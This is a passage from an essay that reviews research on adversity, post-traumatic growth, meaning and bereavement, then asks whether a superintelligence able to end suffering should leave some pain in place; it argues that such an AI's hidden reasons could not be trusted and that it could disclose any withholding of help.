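where *x* is adversity, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how much people typically differ) and adjusted to limit the influence of extreme counts. The curve peaks when *x* is 1.7, at 0.29 standard deviations above people with no adversity. It is back at their level when *x* is about 3.4, which is what Seery and colleagues treat as high adversity. The same calculation for the other measures gives:

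| Measure | Best point on the curve, compared with no adversity | High adversity, compared with no adversity |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 0.29 higher | About the same |
| Post-traumatic stress | 0.28 lower | 0.07 higher |
| Health problems interfering with life | 0.26 lower | 0.20 higher |
| Distress | 0.13 lower | 0.38 higher |

People who had experienced a few bad events did modestly better than people who had experienced none. For distress, this advantage was about a third the size of the harm associated with many events, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used the raw scores. They also found that people with some past adversity were less upset by new misfortunes than people with none or a great deal.

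The case for beneficial hardship depends heavily on those 194 people, who are an unusual group. Their average age was 44, and few people reach that age without a death or serious illness among their family and friends, so some may have forgotten events or rushed through the list. They were also poorer than the people with two to four events, but poverty alone doesn't explain the curve, which remained after Seery and colleagues controlled for income, age, education, health and personality.

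A harder problem is that bereavement made up almost 40% of all the events. A woman with five siblings will attend more funerals than an only child, but she also has more people to call when she is miserable, so she may be doing better because of her siblings rather than the funerals. The researchers looked for signs that people with no adversity were isolated, and found no significant difference in how many lived alone, were outgoing or had never married. Those checks are sensible, but none measures how many people someone loves. Seery and colleagues say that their data can't establish causes.

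In two experiments, young monkeys that researchers had exposed to occasional stress later coped better with new stress than monkeys that had been spared it. In another, infant monkeys that could control the delivery of their food and water grew up less fearful and more inclined to explore than monkeys without that control. If the same is true of children, some of the toughness that people credit to hardship might come from having control over something.

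### Later studies of adversity

Other researchers have mostly found that people who face more adversity do worse. In *Introducing two types of psychological resilience*, the number of stressful events in people's lives correlated 0.33 with symptoms of anxiety and depression and -0.31 with life satisfaction, and a curve fit the data essentially no better than a straight line. In *Childhood adversities and home atmosphere as determinants of resilience in old age*, which followed people born in Helsinki, those with more childhood adversities were less resilient in old age. 27% of the sample reported no adversities, so the study had a fair chance of detecting any benefit of mild adversity. *The accumulation of adverse life events across the life course* also links more bad events with more depression and lower satisfaction.

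Some evidence does link loss to greater resilience. In *Measuring Resilience in Adult Women Using the 10-Items Connor-Davidson Resilience Scale (CD-RISC)*, 46.8% of the women who had suddenly lost someone close scored in the most resilient third, and only 11.4% in the least resilient. Women who had recently had breast cancer scored no higher than women without trauma. The cancers had occurred about two years earlier on average and the other traumas about twenty-three, so time since the event may explain the difference better than the type of event.

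Research on children is also mixed. *Strength-based steeling effects in cascades of parenting adversity* reviews work on "steeling", the idea that moderate trouble at home toughens a child. One team found that teenagers were least distressed when their parents were under moderate stress. But the pattern disappeared when the team used the parents' stress to predict how the teenagers would be doing later.

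The evidence that a lot of adversity harms people is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a little helps them. A cap on pain might still leave people fragile, but these studies give little support to that worry.

### Reported growth and measured growth

People often say that a terrible experience changed them for the better. In 1996, the psychologists Richard Tedeschi and Lawrence Calhoun named this post-traumatic growth and published a questionnaire to measure it. People rate how much they have changed because of the event, for instance whether they feel stronger or closer to others. *Does Growth Require Suffering?* (Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann, 2018) cites a review in which between 58% and 83% of people reported such growth.

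Growth in this sense means more than recovery. Mangelsdorf and her colleagues describe a father who withdraws from his partner and friends after his only child dies of leukaemia. If he later repairs those relationships, he has recovered, but he has grown only if they end up better than they were before the illness.

It is very hard for a bereaved father to tell how his child's death has affected his friendships. He has to judge how good they are now, remember how good they were years ago, and work out how much of the difference is due to the death. He also has an obvious motive for finding some good in it.

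In *Does self-reported posttraumatic growth reflect genuine positive change?* (2009), Frazier and colleagues avoided relying on students' memories by measuring the qualities that are supposed to grow after trauma twice, two months apart. In between, 122 of the students went through something traumatic. Their scores on a questionnaire about how much they had grown were generally unrelated to how much they had actually changed. On average, distress rose among those who thought they had grown and fell among those who had measurably grown.

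Two months is a short time in which to become wiser, and students are not typical of people who suffer. Still, this is the right comparison, and a smaller study supports it. Boals, Bedford and Callahan (2019), in *Perceptions of Change after a Trauma and Perceived Posttraumatic Growth*, followed 64 students who had a traumatic experience during one term, and again the growth questionnaire didn't match measured change. But the students did better when they rated how they had been at the start of term and the researchers worked out the change for them. This suggests that people aren't hopeless at noticing how they have changed, and that the trouble starts when a question asks them to credit the change to a trauma. (Both calculations used the same ratings from the start of term, so some of the match may be artificial.)

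Mangelsdorf and colleagues combined 122 studies that had measured people repeatedly, with 98,436 participants. After major events, people tended to gain in self-esteem, in the quality of their relationships and in their sense of mastery over their lives. These gains followed good events, such as the birth of a child, as well as bad ones, and the researchers found no general evidence that bad events had the stronger effect. They also found no growth in meaning or spirituality. Some of the gains may have happened without the events, since most of the studies with a comparison group showed no significant difference between people who had been through the event and people who hadn't. Young adults, for example, tend to mature over a few years whatever happens to them.

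Some survivors may really have been transformed, with their gains offset in the average by others who got worse. But if more than half had grown as much as they say, the average should still have risen clearly above those of the comparison groups. A later review, which *Character Growth Following Collective Life Events* quotes, also found little evidence that personality improves after adversity, and attributed this to weak methods in much of the research.

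One common explanation of the mismatch is that believing in growth comforts people. *What makes a thriver?* notes that this can't be the whole explanation, because people also report growth after wonderful experiences, when they need no comfort. Perhaps any dramatic event makes people think they must have changed. But if some of the growth after good events is real, people can grow without hardship, for example after the birth of a grandchild.

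### Stress and a meaningful life

Hardship might make a life more meaningful even if it doesn't improve anyone's character. Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2013), in *Some key differences between a happy life and a meaningful life*, surveyed 397 American adults up to three times over a month. They let people decide for themselves what "happy" and "meaningful" meant and asked them to rate their lives on both. The two ratings went closely together, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.70, so the researchers looked for things that went with one after they had controlled for the other:

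| | Happiness, controlling for meaning | Meaning, controlling for happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of stress | -0.47 | 0.18 |
| Number of negative events | -0.38 | 0.18 |
| Number of positive events | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Time spent worrying | -0.24 | 0.11 |
| Share of time feeling bad | -0.59 | 0.04 (could be chance) |
| Share of time feeling bored | -0.20 | -0.22 |

Among equally happy people in this sample, those with more stress tended to find more meaning in life. But stressed people are usually less happy, and less happy people usually find less meaning. If we work backwards from the published figures, using the standard formula for controlling for a variable, the correlation with meaning before controlling for happiness is about -0.2 for stress and -0.1 for negative events. So people with more stress probably rated their lives as slightly less meaningful, although writers often report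 the study as finding that stressed people have more meaningful lives.

Baumeister and colleagues have a good explanation for the narrower finding. They think people who are involved in something important will worry about it. Parents who spent more time looking after their children reported more meaning but no more happiness. A father who lies awake over his daughter's exams is stressed because she matters to him. On this explanation, the daughter gives his life meaning and the stress is a side effect. A drug that stopped him lying awake wouldn't make her matter less, provided he still helped her revise.

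The other rows support the same conclusion. How often people felt bad had no clear link to how meaningful they found their lives, and good events were more strongly associated with meaning than bad events were. Boredom was associated with less happiness and less meaning. The researchers call their results tentative because they tested so many correlations that some would look significant by chance. The British Psychological Society adds that the findings may apply only to North America.

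### Meaning in poor countries

Comparisons between countries seem to support the idea that hardship makes lives more meaningful. *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* (Oishi and Diener, 2014) compared 132 countries using a worldwide Gallup poll from 2007. The poll covered more than 140,000 people, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life*. People in rich countries were much more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor countries were more likely to find their lives meaningful.

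Oishi and Diener found that people in poor countries were more likely to say their lives had meaning, partly because they were more religious. Religion still helped explain the difference after they allowed for education, birth rates and how individualistic each country was. If religion supplies the meaning, poverty is at most an indirect cause, and religious people who are rich can also find their lives meaningful.

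Drawing conclusions about individuals from country averages is also risky. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life* reports a correlation of -0.33 between average meaning and average satisfaction across nations, but a positive correlation among individuals. Similarly, the most religious countries tend to be less happy, but even in unhappy religious countries the most religious people are the happiest. So we can't infer from a comparison of Sierra Leone with Sweden whether becoming poorer would make a Swede's life more meaningful.

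The wording of a question can also change comparisons between countries. In *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures*, which covers 22 countries, national income correlated at 0.58 with where people placed themselves on a ladder from the worst to the best possible life, but at only 0.05 with their satisfaction with life. Answers to a single question about meaning could depend just as much on its wording.

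People may also turn to meaning because they lack other sources of happiness. *Financial Resources, Meaning and Happiness* (2022) argues that people with money can buy pleasant experiences and pay others to do their chores, while people without it have to rely more on sources that cost little, such as religion, close relationships and a sense of purpose. This is an admirable way to cope with being poor, but it isn't a reason to keep people poor.

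### Effort, and suffering that people choose

There is better evidence that effort makes things feel worthwhile. In *The IKEA Effect* (2012), Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely had some people assemble a plain storage box and gave others the same box ready-made. The builders offered an average of 78 cents to keep their boxes, and the others offered 48 cents. In another experiment, people who had to stop before finishing their box offered much less than people who completed it, so the work added value only when it was finished. These experiments measured what people would pay rather than meaning, but Aidan Campbell and colleagues reported in *Experimental evidence that exerting effort increases meaning* (2025) that effort also makes tasks feel more meaningful.

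People assigned to a task by an experimenter may call it meaningful to justify the trouble they took. Even if the extra meaning is genuine, the experiments support a link between meaning and effort, not pain, because assembling a box is mildly tedious but painless.

In *The Sweet Spot* (2021), the psychologist Paul Bloom separates suffering that people choose from suffering that happens to them. People choose very hot curries, horror films and saunas because the discomfort adds to the pleasure. They also run marathons, climb mountains and bring up children, knowing these will be hard, because they want more from life than pleasure. Bloom thinks chosen suffering of this sort is an important part of a good life. He doesn't think the same of unchosen suffering such as cancer or the death of a child, and he is sceptical of claims that such things improve people.

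Bloom's distinction between chosen and unchosen hardship helps make sense of the research. The evidence of benefit is weak for the events on the list that Seery and colleagues used, nearly all of which are unchosen. The link between stress and meaning in Baumeister's survey is easier to understand, because the stress came partly from things like parenthood that most people take on willingly.

But in many lives, chosen and unchosen suffering are hard to separate. A couple who choose to have a son accept that they will lose sleep. They don't choose for him to develop leukaemia, although they know children sometimes fall ill. If he does, the years of looking after him may become the most meaningful of their lives. That meaning would come from caring for someone they had chosen to love, and they would still much rather he were well. An involuntary hardship can also lead to a chosen one, as when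 a man who loses a leg decides to train for the Paralympics. Many people find equally absorbing goals without losing a leg, and he might have too.

### Who answers the surveys

Surveys of hardship leave out the people it has harmed most. Suppose an earthquake hits a town of 100 people, each with a well-being of 5 out of 10. Ten die. Twenty fall to 2 and are too ill, drunk or miserable to fill in questionnaires. The other seventy rise to 5.5. A researcher who surveys only those seventy will conclude that the earthquake raised well-being by half a point. If we include the twenty who didn't answer, the survivors' average is about 4.7, and that doesn't count the loss to the ten who died.

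Nobody knows how much missing people distort the results of the real studies. Seery and colleagues recruited households by telephone, so people in prison, in hospital or on the street were unlikely to take part. Of those who did, 83% answered again later, and those who dropped out had been no more distressed at the start than those who stayed. Missing people would mostly make severe adversity look less harmful than it is, but their absence wouldn't so easily explain why people with a few bad events did better than people with none.

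Survivors also interpret what happened to them. A woman who has spent four years recovering from an attack has good reason to believe that the experience made her stronger, since the alternative is that she lost four years for nothing. Her friends shouldn't argue with her. But Barbara Ehrenreich complains that a "tyranny of positive thinking" adds to the burdens of people who are suffering, and Brady agrees that some forms of positivity do this. A patient who feels no wiser after chemotherapy, for example, can end up feeling that she has failed to make good use of her illness.

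### Getting the same strength another way

Even if a few misfortunes do toughen people, they may be able to gain the same strength in other ways. Before vaccination, people who survived smallpox were immune to it for life. Vaccines later provided immunity without the disease, so children no longer needed to catch smallpox to be protected. Psychologists use the term "stress inoculation" for the idea that small, manageable difficulties prepare people for larger ones.

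If toughness works like immunity, several kinds of experience might build it without serious hardship. The infant monkeys became bolder by controlling their own food and water. People in the studies that Mangelsdorf and colleagues combined gained a sense of mastery after good events as well as bad ones. Children can learn to manage fear on a climbing wall and disappointment by losing at chess. None of these has been shown to replace every effect of hardship, so parents who protect a child from every difficulty may be making a mistake. But a parent who worries about this can offer challenges such as climbing, and has no reason to want the child to suffer a serious loss, such as a death in the family.

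People also need less toughness when they have less to endure. Someone who will never be seriously ill has less use for the fortitude to bear illness, just as people born after smallpox was eradicated have no use for immunity to it. The argument that hardship is useful because it toughens people is therefore strongest in a world where they already face a lot of it.

Hick can reply that this treats virtue as a tool, and that it matters how a person acquired it. Two mountain guides might be equally patient with nervous beginners, though one learned patience during a winter when two of her friends died and the other has been patient since childhood. Their clients might notice no difference, but Hick would say that the first guide's patience is worth more because she earned it.

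Her patience is probably not a better virtue, though many people would admire her more for what she has come through. Aristotle thought that a person who does the right thing gladly is better than one who has to overcome temptation first. People don't usually think less of a kind man because kindness comes easily to him. This is a particular difficulty for Hick, because Christians traditionally believe that God is perfectly good and never had to become so.

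Internet Infidels' *A Response to Clement Dore's Soul-Making Theodicy* distinguishes the view that virtuous dispositions are valuable in themselves from the view that virtuous responses to evil are. A disposition can exist without any evil to respond to, so someone born patient already has it. Responses do need something bad to respond to, but a generous person would still rather that nobody were hungry.

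Even if earned virtue is better, people can earn it without disaster. The second guide might have been born impatient and become patient through ten years of teaching beginners to tie knots. She would have made thousands of the "right decisions in situations of challenge" that Hick asks for, without anyone dying. If Hick is right about ready-made virtue, he has given a reason to keep difficulty and temptation in the world, but the world contains much more hardship than that.

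Compassion may be the one benefit of hardship that people can't fully gain in other ways. A widow often finds that the most helpful visitor is another widow, who knows what it is like to live with the loss. It isn't obvious that anyone could learn this from a book or a safe challenge such as a climbing wall. The case of Jo Cameron, who feels almost no pain, suggests that people can be kind without having suffered severely, but she may lack the understanding that the visiting widow has. Grieving people value that understanding highly, though it wouldn't be needed in a world without grief.

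## Whether love requires grief

Grief is one of the best candidates for a kind of suffering that a good life can't do without, because it seems to be part of love itself. Most people would gladly live in a world without malaria, but many would hesitate to live in one without grief. If a man died and his wife felt nothing, her friends would wonder whether she had ever loved him.

### The parts of grief

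Suppose that Ruth's husband, Sam, dies after forty years of marriage. Her grief has at least four parts:

- **Judgement.** She believes that someone irreplaceable is gone.
- **Longing.** She wants him back, and her thoughts keep returning to him.
- **Disruption.** She has to cook for one, and she no longer knows what to do with a Sunday.
- **Pain.** It hurts, and on some mornings it hurts too much for her to get up.

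Love seems to require the judgement. If Ruth thought any pleasant man would do as well as Sam, she valued having a husband more than she valued him. Love seems to require longing too, since someone who didn't care whether Sam came back for an afternoon would hardly count as loving him.

The disruption a death causes depends more on how people arrange their lives than on how much they loved the person who died. A woman whose grown-up son lives in Australia may see almost nothing in her week change when he dies, although she loved him more than anyone. A shopkeeper whose business partner dies may have to rebuild his whole working life, even if he never liked the man.

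Even the judgement and the longing need only be things that a person would feel if someone they loved died. The spouse who dies first never grieves for the other, although C. S. Lewis wrote after his wife's death that bereavement is a "universal and integral part of our experience of love" (quoted in Tillman 2025, *Love and Other Emotions Across Time*). Sam didn't love Ruth any less because he died before her. At most, love required that he would have grieved if she had died first, so people who never lost anyone could love each other as much as we do. The remaining question is whether being ready to grieve has to include being ready to suffer.

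### Nussbaum on her mother's death

In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), Nussbaum argues that emotions are judgements about the value of things that people don't fully control. Her main example is her grief for her mother. To grieve, on her account, is to recognise that someone who matters enormously to one's own life is dead. *Do Reasons Expire?* (Marušić 2018) quotes Nussbaum's description of being about to telephone her mother with some news and then picturing her in the hospital bed. So many of Nussbaum's plans and expectations involved her mother that knowing she was dead disrupted all of them.

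This is a strong case that grief belongs to love, because anyone who loved her mother and understood that she had died would make the same judgement. But it doesn't clearly show that pain is essential. Nussbaum doesn't think that grief must include any particular bodily feeling, such as a tight chest. If the judgement is what makes something grief, a daughter who made it and felt no pain would still be grieving. Nussbaum could reply that nobody can fully accept such a loss and stay calm, but that may be true only of people as they are now.

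### Widowed people in Detroit

Researchers usually meet bereaved people only after the death, so they can't tell how happy the marriage was or whether the survivor was already depressed. Bonanno, Wortman and colleagues (2002), in *Resilience to Loss and Chronic Grief*, avoided this problem by using a survey of 1,532 married people in the Detroit area. Some of them later lost their spouses, and 205 of these answered questions again 6 and 18 months after the death. The first interview had taken place about two and a half years before it, on average. The researchers sorted people by how their symptoms of depression changed:

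| Pattern | Share | Symptoms of depression |
|---|---|---|
| Resilient | 45.9% | Low before the death, with no marked rise afterwards |
| Chronic grief | 15.6% | Low before, much higher at 6 and 18 months |
| Common grief | 10.7% | Low before, higher at 6 months, back to normal by 18 |
| Depressed, then improved | 10.2% | High before, lower at 6 and 18 months |
| Chronic depression | 7.8% | High throughout |
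| Other patterns | 9.8% | Various, including delayed grief (3.9%) |

Bonanno and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 65% of bereavement specialists believed that people who don't grieve visibly are usually in denial or holding grief back. Others suspected that such people were cold or had never been very attached. Bonanno and colleagues found no sign of this. Before their spouses died, the resilient group had rated their marriages about as highly as the people who later grieved, and interviewers had found them just as warm. The resilient group had, however, been more accepting of death.

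The resilient group still reported grief symptoms such as yearning and intrusive memories six months after the death, though they scored about half as high as the chronic grievers (4.2 against 8.3). The study can't show how they felt in the first weeks, when many may have been miserable.

The people with chronic grief had been more dependent on their spouses. This is hard to interpret because one of the statements used to measure dependence was that nobody could ever take the spouse's place, which many people would call love. But the chronic grievers also scored higher than the resilient group on general dependence, which included being terrified of losing a close friend. Their spouses were also more likely to have been healthy, so the deaths had probably come as more of a shock. A dependent temperament and a greater shock would both make grief more painful without making the love any greater.

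The people whose depression lifted after their spouse died had given their marriages the worst ratings, and all of their spouses had been ill. So relief may sometimes reflect a bad marriage. But how much someone grieves is a poor measure of how much they loved. If Ruth recovers in three months and her neighbour takes three years, we can't infer that the neighbour loved her husband more.

### How many people recover quickly

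The size of the resilient group is less certain. Of the 319 people in the survey who lost a spouse, 114 missed at least one of the later interviews, most often because they were ill or had died. The remaining 205 were 72 years old on average, and 180 of them were women.

Estimates of resilience also depend on statistical methods. ASU News' *Natural resilience to major life stressors not as common as thought* describes how Frank Infurna and Suniya Luthar reanalysed data that other researchers had used to argue that most people are resilient. They allowed some groups in the model to be steady and others to vary widely from year to year. Among people who had lost their jobs, the resilient share fell from 81% to about 48%. Among people who had been widowed, resilience went from the most common pattern to the least common.

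The answer also depends on what researchers ask. *The Multidimensional Nature of Resilience to Spousal Loss* (2017) followed 421 Australians who were widowed during a long-running household survey. According to a summary by the New England Journal of Medicine, 66% were resilient in life satisfaction, but only 19% in how often they felt bad. Only 8% were resilient on all five measures of well-being and health, and 20% on none. Evidently many widowed people are satisfied with their lives overall but still often feel bad.

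*Prolonged grief disorder* is at the other extreme. People with it are disabled by intense longing for the dead person, or preoccupation with them, for at least 6 months by the World Health Organization's definition or 12 by the American one. *When the body speaks of loss* puts its prevalence at 3 to 10% of bereaved adults in the general population, while *Associated Comorbidities and Clinical Features of Prolonged Grief Disorder Diagnosis* cites recent pooled estimates of 10 to 15%. One reason the estimates differ is that many studies use questionnaires that weren't designed for the current definitions. *On estimating ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR prolonged grief disorder prevalence* (Eisma, 2026) criticizes the estimate in *Global prevalence of prolonged grief disorder during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) on these grounds. Someone can think that grief is part of love and still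 want doctors to treat people with the disorder, because their grief still disables them long after most people have begun to recover.

### What Moller regrets about recovery

In *Love and Death*, Moller (2007) starts from the finding that many bereaved people recover within months. He considers what he calls the Adaptive Theory, which holds that the best reaction to a loss is the one that is best for the person who suffers it. Since grief is unpleasant and people who don't grieve seem to suffer no harm as a result, the theory suggests that the best amount of grief is little or none.

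Moller thinks people who recover quickly from a spouse's death really did love that person, because they made sacrifices for their spouse and suffered over even the spouse's small misfortunes. He compares them to young academics who badly want a permanent job, don't get it, and are about as happy as before within a few months. Both groups cared, and they recover because people are good at adapting.

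He still finds two things to regret. One is that we matter less to each other than we thought. If a baseball team plays just as well after losing a pitcher, it didn't need him much, and if Ruth is soon as happy as ever with a new husband, Sam may have been easier to replace than he thought. But Ruth didn't value Sam only for making her happy, the way a team values a pitcher for winning games. Sam might like her to miss him, but if he hoped his death would ruin her life, that would suggest he didn't love her much.

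Moller's other regret is more convincing. He thinks people perceive value partly through their emotions. Ruth benefits when her grief fades, but while she still knows that Sam is dead, she can no longer take in how much she has lost. Aaron Smuts replies in *Love and Death: The Problem of Resilience* that our real dismay is at the prospect of no longer caring about the person at all.

To show that these worries have some force, Moller imagines the Super-resilient, who would risk their lives for their spouses but shrug when their spouses die and check what is on television. Most people find them disturbing. He also imagines the Sub-resilient, whose grief is as fresh after fifty years as after half an hour, and who think the rest of us are shallow. Moller doesn't recommend becoming like the Sub-resilient. He allows that our present resilience may be best overall, and claims only that it has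 a drawback.

The Super-resilient not only feel no pain but also stop thinking about the dead person. If a Super-resilient widow turned off the television, got out the photographs and wished that her husband were there, she would be much less disturbing, even if she felt no pain. So the example is better evidence that love requires longing and attention than that it requires suffering.

### Why grief fades when its reason doesn't

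Marušić's mother died suddenly at 55. He expected the pain to last for the rest of his life, but within a few weeks he was surprised to find himself living much as before. This puzzled him because his reason for grieving was that she had died, and she was still dead. It doesn't seem wrong to grieve less as the years go by, but it is hard to say why.

The passing of time can't by itself explain why someone would have less reason to grieve. Marušić imagines a man who survives a car crash that kills his mother and wakes from a coma ten years later. When he learns that she died a decade ago, he has as much reason to grieve as if she had just died. The need to get on with life doesn't explain it either. It shows that grieving less would be good for the mourner, but his grief is about his mother, not himself. Marušić compares grieving less for this reason to believing something because the belief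 is comforting.

Nussbaum thinks grief fades because people gradually rebuild their expectations, so that eventually her mother *had been*, rather than was, a central part of her life. Marušić answers that this change looks like a further loss. His own mother missed the birth of her grandchildren, which seems to be another reason to grieve. He concludes that mourners have "double vision". They can see their grief as a response to a death, which gives them no reason to stop grieving, or as a process of healing, which ends, but they can't combine the two views.

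Part of the puzzle disappears if a reason can make a feeling appropriate without requiring it all the time. A painting is still worth admiring after the visitors have gone home. Similarly, Ruth may have reason to grieve whenever she thinks of Sam, but no duty to think of him all day. This doesn't explain why thinking of him should also hurt less, so part of Marušić's puzzle remains. But his own experience supports the idea that love doesn't require pain, because he says his love for his mother has outlasted his grief.

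### What grief can teach

In *Regret, Resilience, and the Nature of Grief*, Cholbi (2018) argues that Moller pays too much attention to how long the suffering lasts. He describes grief as a long process of attending to someone's death, which can include anger, anxiety and even joy as well as sadness. He thinks grief is about the relationship, which death has changed. After Sam dies, for example, Ruth can still forgive him for things he did, but he can no longer forgive her. She has to work out what sort of relationship she can have with him now.

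Much of what she cared about and planned also depended on him, so she has to ask who she is without him. She may discover that she kept up the garden only because he loved it, or that she wants to move to the coast. Cholbi thinks this self-knowledge is the main good of grief, and that someone who grieves badly can miss it.

This claim values grief as a means of learning what we care about, but people also learn that when they retire, emigrate or have a child. Perhaps only grief could teach Ruth what Sam in particular meant to her. But she could learn that by thinking about him, and it isn't obvious that the thinking has to hurt.

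### A treatment that removes only the pain

Suppose that two weeks after Sam's funeral, a doctor offers Ruth a treatment that would take away only the pain. She would still remember Sam, believe that nobody could replace him, and want him back, but none of this would hurt. No such treatment exists, and painless longing for someone who is never coming back is hard to imagine. But such longing may be possible, since people sometimes half enjoy missing a partner who is due back on Friday.

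Pearce would tell her to take the treatment, and would want her to register the loss through gradients of well-being instead of grief. Yudkowsky would probably tell her to wait, because he wants heartbreak to remain part of life. But he would probably tell her to accept treatment if the grief began to destroy her.

Nussbaum's theory gives a less definite answer than one might expect. If the treatment leaves Ruth's judgement intact, it preserves what Nussbaum considers the core of grief. Nussbaum would have to suspect that the treatment dulls the judgement unnoticed, so that Ruth would say the right words about Sam without fully believing them.

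Moller would warn Ruth that she might know Sam was dead without taking it in. He cites people with emotional disorders who make terrible decisions because bad outcomes no longer seem bad to them. But those people have lost much more than Ruth would. She would still long for Sam, and longing is a way of registering that he mattered. Moller might not even tell her to refuse, since a drawback can be worth accepting.

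Cholbi would ask whether she would keep thinking about Sam. Pain is hard to ignore, and without it she might drift back to work and never ask what his death had changed. If her longing kept her attention on him, she would lose little of what Cholbi values by having the treatment. He regards suffering as essential to grief, so he might say that she was no longer grieving, but she could still learn what people learn by grieving.

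Marušić would point out that "you will feel better" is no reason to think Sam's death less terrible. It can still be a good reason to take a medicine, just as someone can take a sleeping pill without deciding that her worries are unfounded. He would also understand if the grieving woman recoiled from the offer of medicine. In *The loss remains, so why does intense grief usually fade?*, published in Psyche, he says that talking about resilience to someone who is grieving changes the subject, because she is concerned with the person who died.

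It may help Ruth to imagine what Sam would want. He would probably want her to remember him and wish he were there, but it is much harder to believe he would want her to lie awake in pain if she could do both without it. She might still refuse the treatment because the pain feels like the last thing she can do for him, and nobody should force it on her. But accepting it would not be a betrayal. If the treatment is reversible, it might be sensible to try it for a week and see whether she still thinks of him in the same way.

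### What people would grieve for if death were rare

If medicine made death rare, people would still lose each other, as Calypso lost Odysseus. A daughter might stop speaking to her father, or a husband might fall out of love. *Varieties of Grieving* describes grief for someone who is still alive but no longer the person they were, so that the griever can't confide in them or make plans with them as before. Medicine might prevent the illnesses that change people this way, but people who lived for centuries could also change beyond recognition while healthy.

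Longer lives would leave more time for such losses. If 1% of couples separated each year, about 63% would have separated within a century, and almost all within a thousand years. In some couples both partners would be glad to part, but often one would not.

This kind of grief differs from Ruth's because the other person is still alive. A father whose daughter hasn't spoken to him for thirty years can write to her and apologise, and his pain might push him to do it. Ruth's pain can't bring Sam back, so the father has more reason than she does to be wary of the treatment. But his longing for his daughter might be enough to make him write, even without the pain.

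## What a superintelligence should conclude

Ruth could refuse a treatment for grief, or try it for a week, without deciding anything for her neighbours, but a superintelligence that could end suffering would be deciding for everyone. Doing nothing would also be a decision, since it would leave people in pain the AI could have stopped.

Yudkowsky doesn't say what a superintelligence should do. Near the end of *Serious Stories*, he asks whether there is any reason to keep pain except "status quo bias" (an unreasonable preference for things as they are) "and a handful of worn rationalizations". He also asks whether there is any point in delaying the complete removal of pain if people will choose it eventually, but he answers neither question.

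Nate Soares, who also works on AI safety, is more definite in *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?* He agrees with people who tell him that a life without problems would be terrible, and he thinks an AI that gave everyone whatever they asked for could take the joy and meaning out of life. He would rather it leave people real decisions, obstacles and the chance to get things wrong. But he also wants to end senseless death and stop brief mistakes from having horrific, irreversible consequences. On this view, a restaurant could still fail because its owner chose a bad street, but a driver who glanced at the radio would not kill a child.

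Soares doesn't say where between the restaurant and the child the limit should fall. He opposes settling such questions by giving the AI a list of philosophers' current best guesses, because he thinks some are wrong. He hopes people will eventually build an AI that cares about the same things they do, though he sensibly wouldn't attempt this with the first powerful AIs. But people disagree about whether heartbreak is worth keeping, so an AI that shared their values would face the same disagreement and have to act while it remained unresolved.

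The economist Daron Acemoglu imagines a drug called fantasia that makes people healthier, happier and longer-lived, but also leads them to withdraw from work, politics and each other. He thinks most people wouldn't want to take it, and he is probably right. But his objection about lost agency wouldn't apply to a drug that brought health and happiness and left people as keen as ever to vote and see their friends. His objection is therefore a reason to protect people's involvement in the world, which they could have without pain.

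### Four cases

Suppose the AI has to deal with a famine, a child with leukaemia, a man whose wife has left him, and a climber who has fallen into a crevasse. The four views would recommend roughly the following:

| | Value depends on exposure to loss | Path of courage | End all suffering | Chosen difficulty is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famine | End it | End it | End it | End it |
| Child's leukaemia | Cure it | Cure it | Cure it | Cure it |
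| Broken heart | Leave the pain, as part of love | Leave the pain unless it starts to destroy him | Replace the pain with a lower level of well-being | Let him decide |
| Climber's fall | Allow climbs on which she could die | Save her life, but let a broken leg hurt | Save her life and stop the pain | Let her choose the danger, and rescue her if she calls |

All four views agree about the famine and the leukaemia, so an AI could start relieving much of the worst suffering in the world without knowing which is right.

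The most plausible version of the first view still belongs in this agreement. It requires that people be exposed to loss, and even if the AI cures every child who falls ill, people who love each other could still part, as Odysseus left Calypso. A strict defender might want the AI to let a few children die so that parents remain exposed to losing a child.

People who hold these views disagree about what the heartbroken man should feel and who should decide that, but none of them would make his wife come back. They also disagree about how much danger to allow on the mountain, though only those who want zones without rescue would refuse to help a climber who called for it.

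### How an AI's position differs from God's

An AI that left people in pain for their own good would be in a similar position to the God of theodicy, but its choice would be harder to defend. A theodicist usually already believes, on other grounds, that a good God made the world, so if they can't find a reason why God would allow leukaemia, they can say that God knows more than we do. An AI has no grounds for assuming that anyone good arranged the present amount of pain. If it looks hard for a reason to leave a child ill and can't find one, it should conclude that there probably isn't one.

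A superintelligence might have a reason for withholding help that people can't understand. But people couldn't tell an AI with a good hidden reason from one that was mistaken or didn't care, so they would be unwise to take its word that such a reason exists. It could at least tell them that it was withholding help and let them object.

In the Book of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's ten children to test Job's faith, and never tells Job about the test. Afterwards God gives him ten more children and twice as many animals as he had before. Nebel says in *Status Quo Bias* (2015) that in one important respect Job should not prefer this outcome, because new children don't replace the ones who died. The dead children also have a complaint, since Job may have gained a deeper understanding of God, but they only lost their lives. Hick could promise that such victims would go on growing after death. An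 AI can't offer an afterlife, so someone who starves in a famine it permits gets nothing in return.

Parents are a more favourable comparison. A good father lets his daughter fall off her bicycle, even though he could keep holding the saddle. But he doesn't let her fall into a fire, and he expects her to make more of these decisions herself as she grows up. The comparison supports a limit like the one Soares wants, but it gives much less support to an AI that lets adults suffer terribly because it thinks suffering will make them better people.

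### The Worthing Saga

Orson Scott Card's novel *The Worthing Saga* tells the story of such a decision from the point of view of the people it affects. The hidden protectors of the human worlds stop protecting them, and the novel opens that night in the village of Flat Harbor. A small girl named Sala wakes up screaming that her grandmother is dead. Her father, Elmo, remembers burying the old woman a year or more ago, but her body is in the bed, still warm, and a guest remembers her serving soup the evening before. In his grief, Elmo throws his wife against a table. None of them has ever seen one person hurt another. By noon nearly everyone in the village is injured, including a clerk whose donkey kicked him in the stomach and a gravedigger who crushed his foot with a pick.

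Nobody in Flat Harbor agreed to this, or to the protection before it. The protection had calmed the villagers' anger without their knowledge, and it seems to have altered their memories too, so that a death last night felt like an old one. The protectors could have told the villagers the truth and asked which kinds of help they wanted to keep, and the clerk could have learned the truth without being kicked by a donkey. That weakens the defense that the protectors were ending a deception, though deceiving people about their own mother's death is certainly hard to justify.

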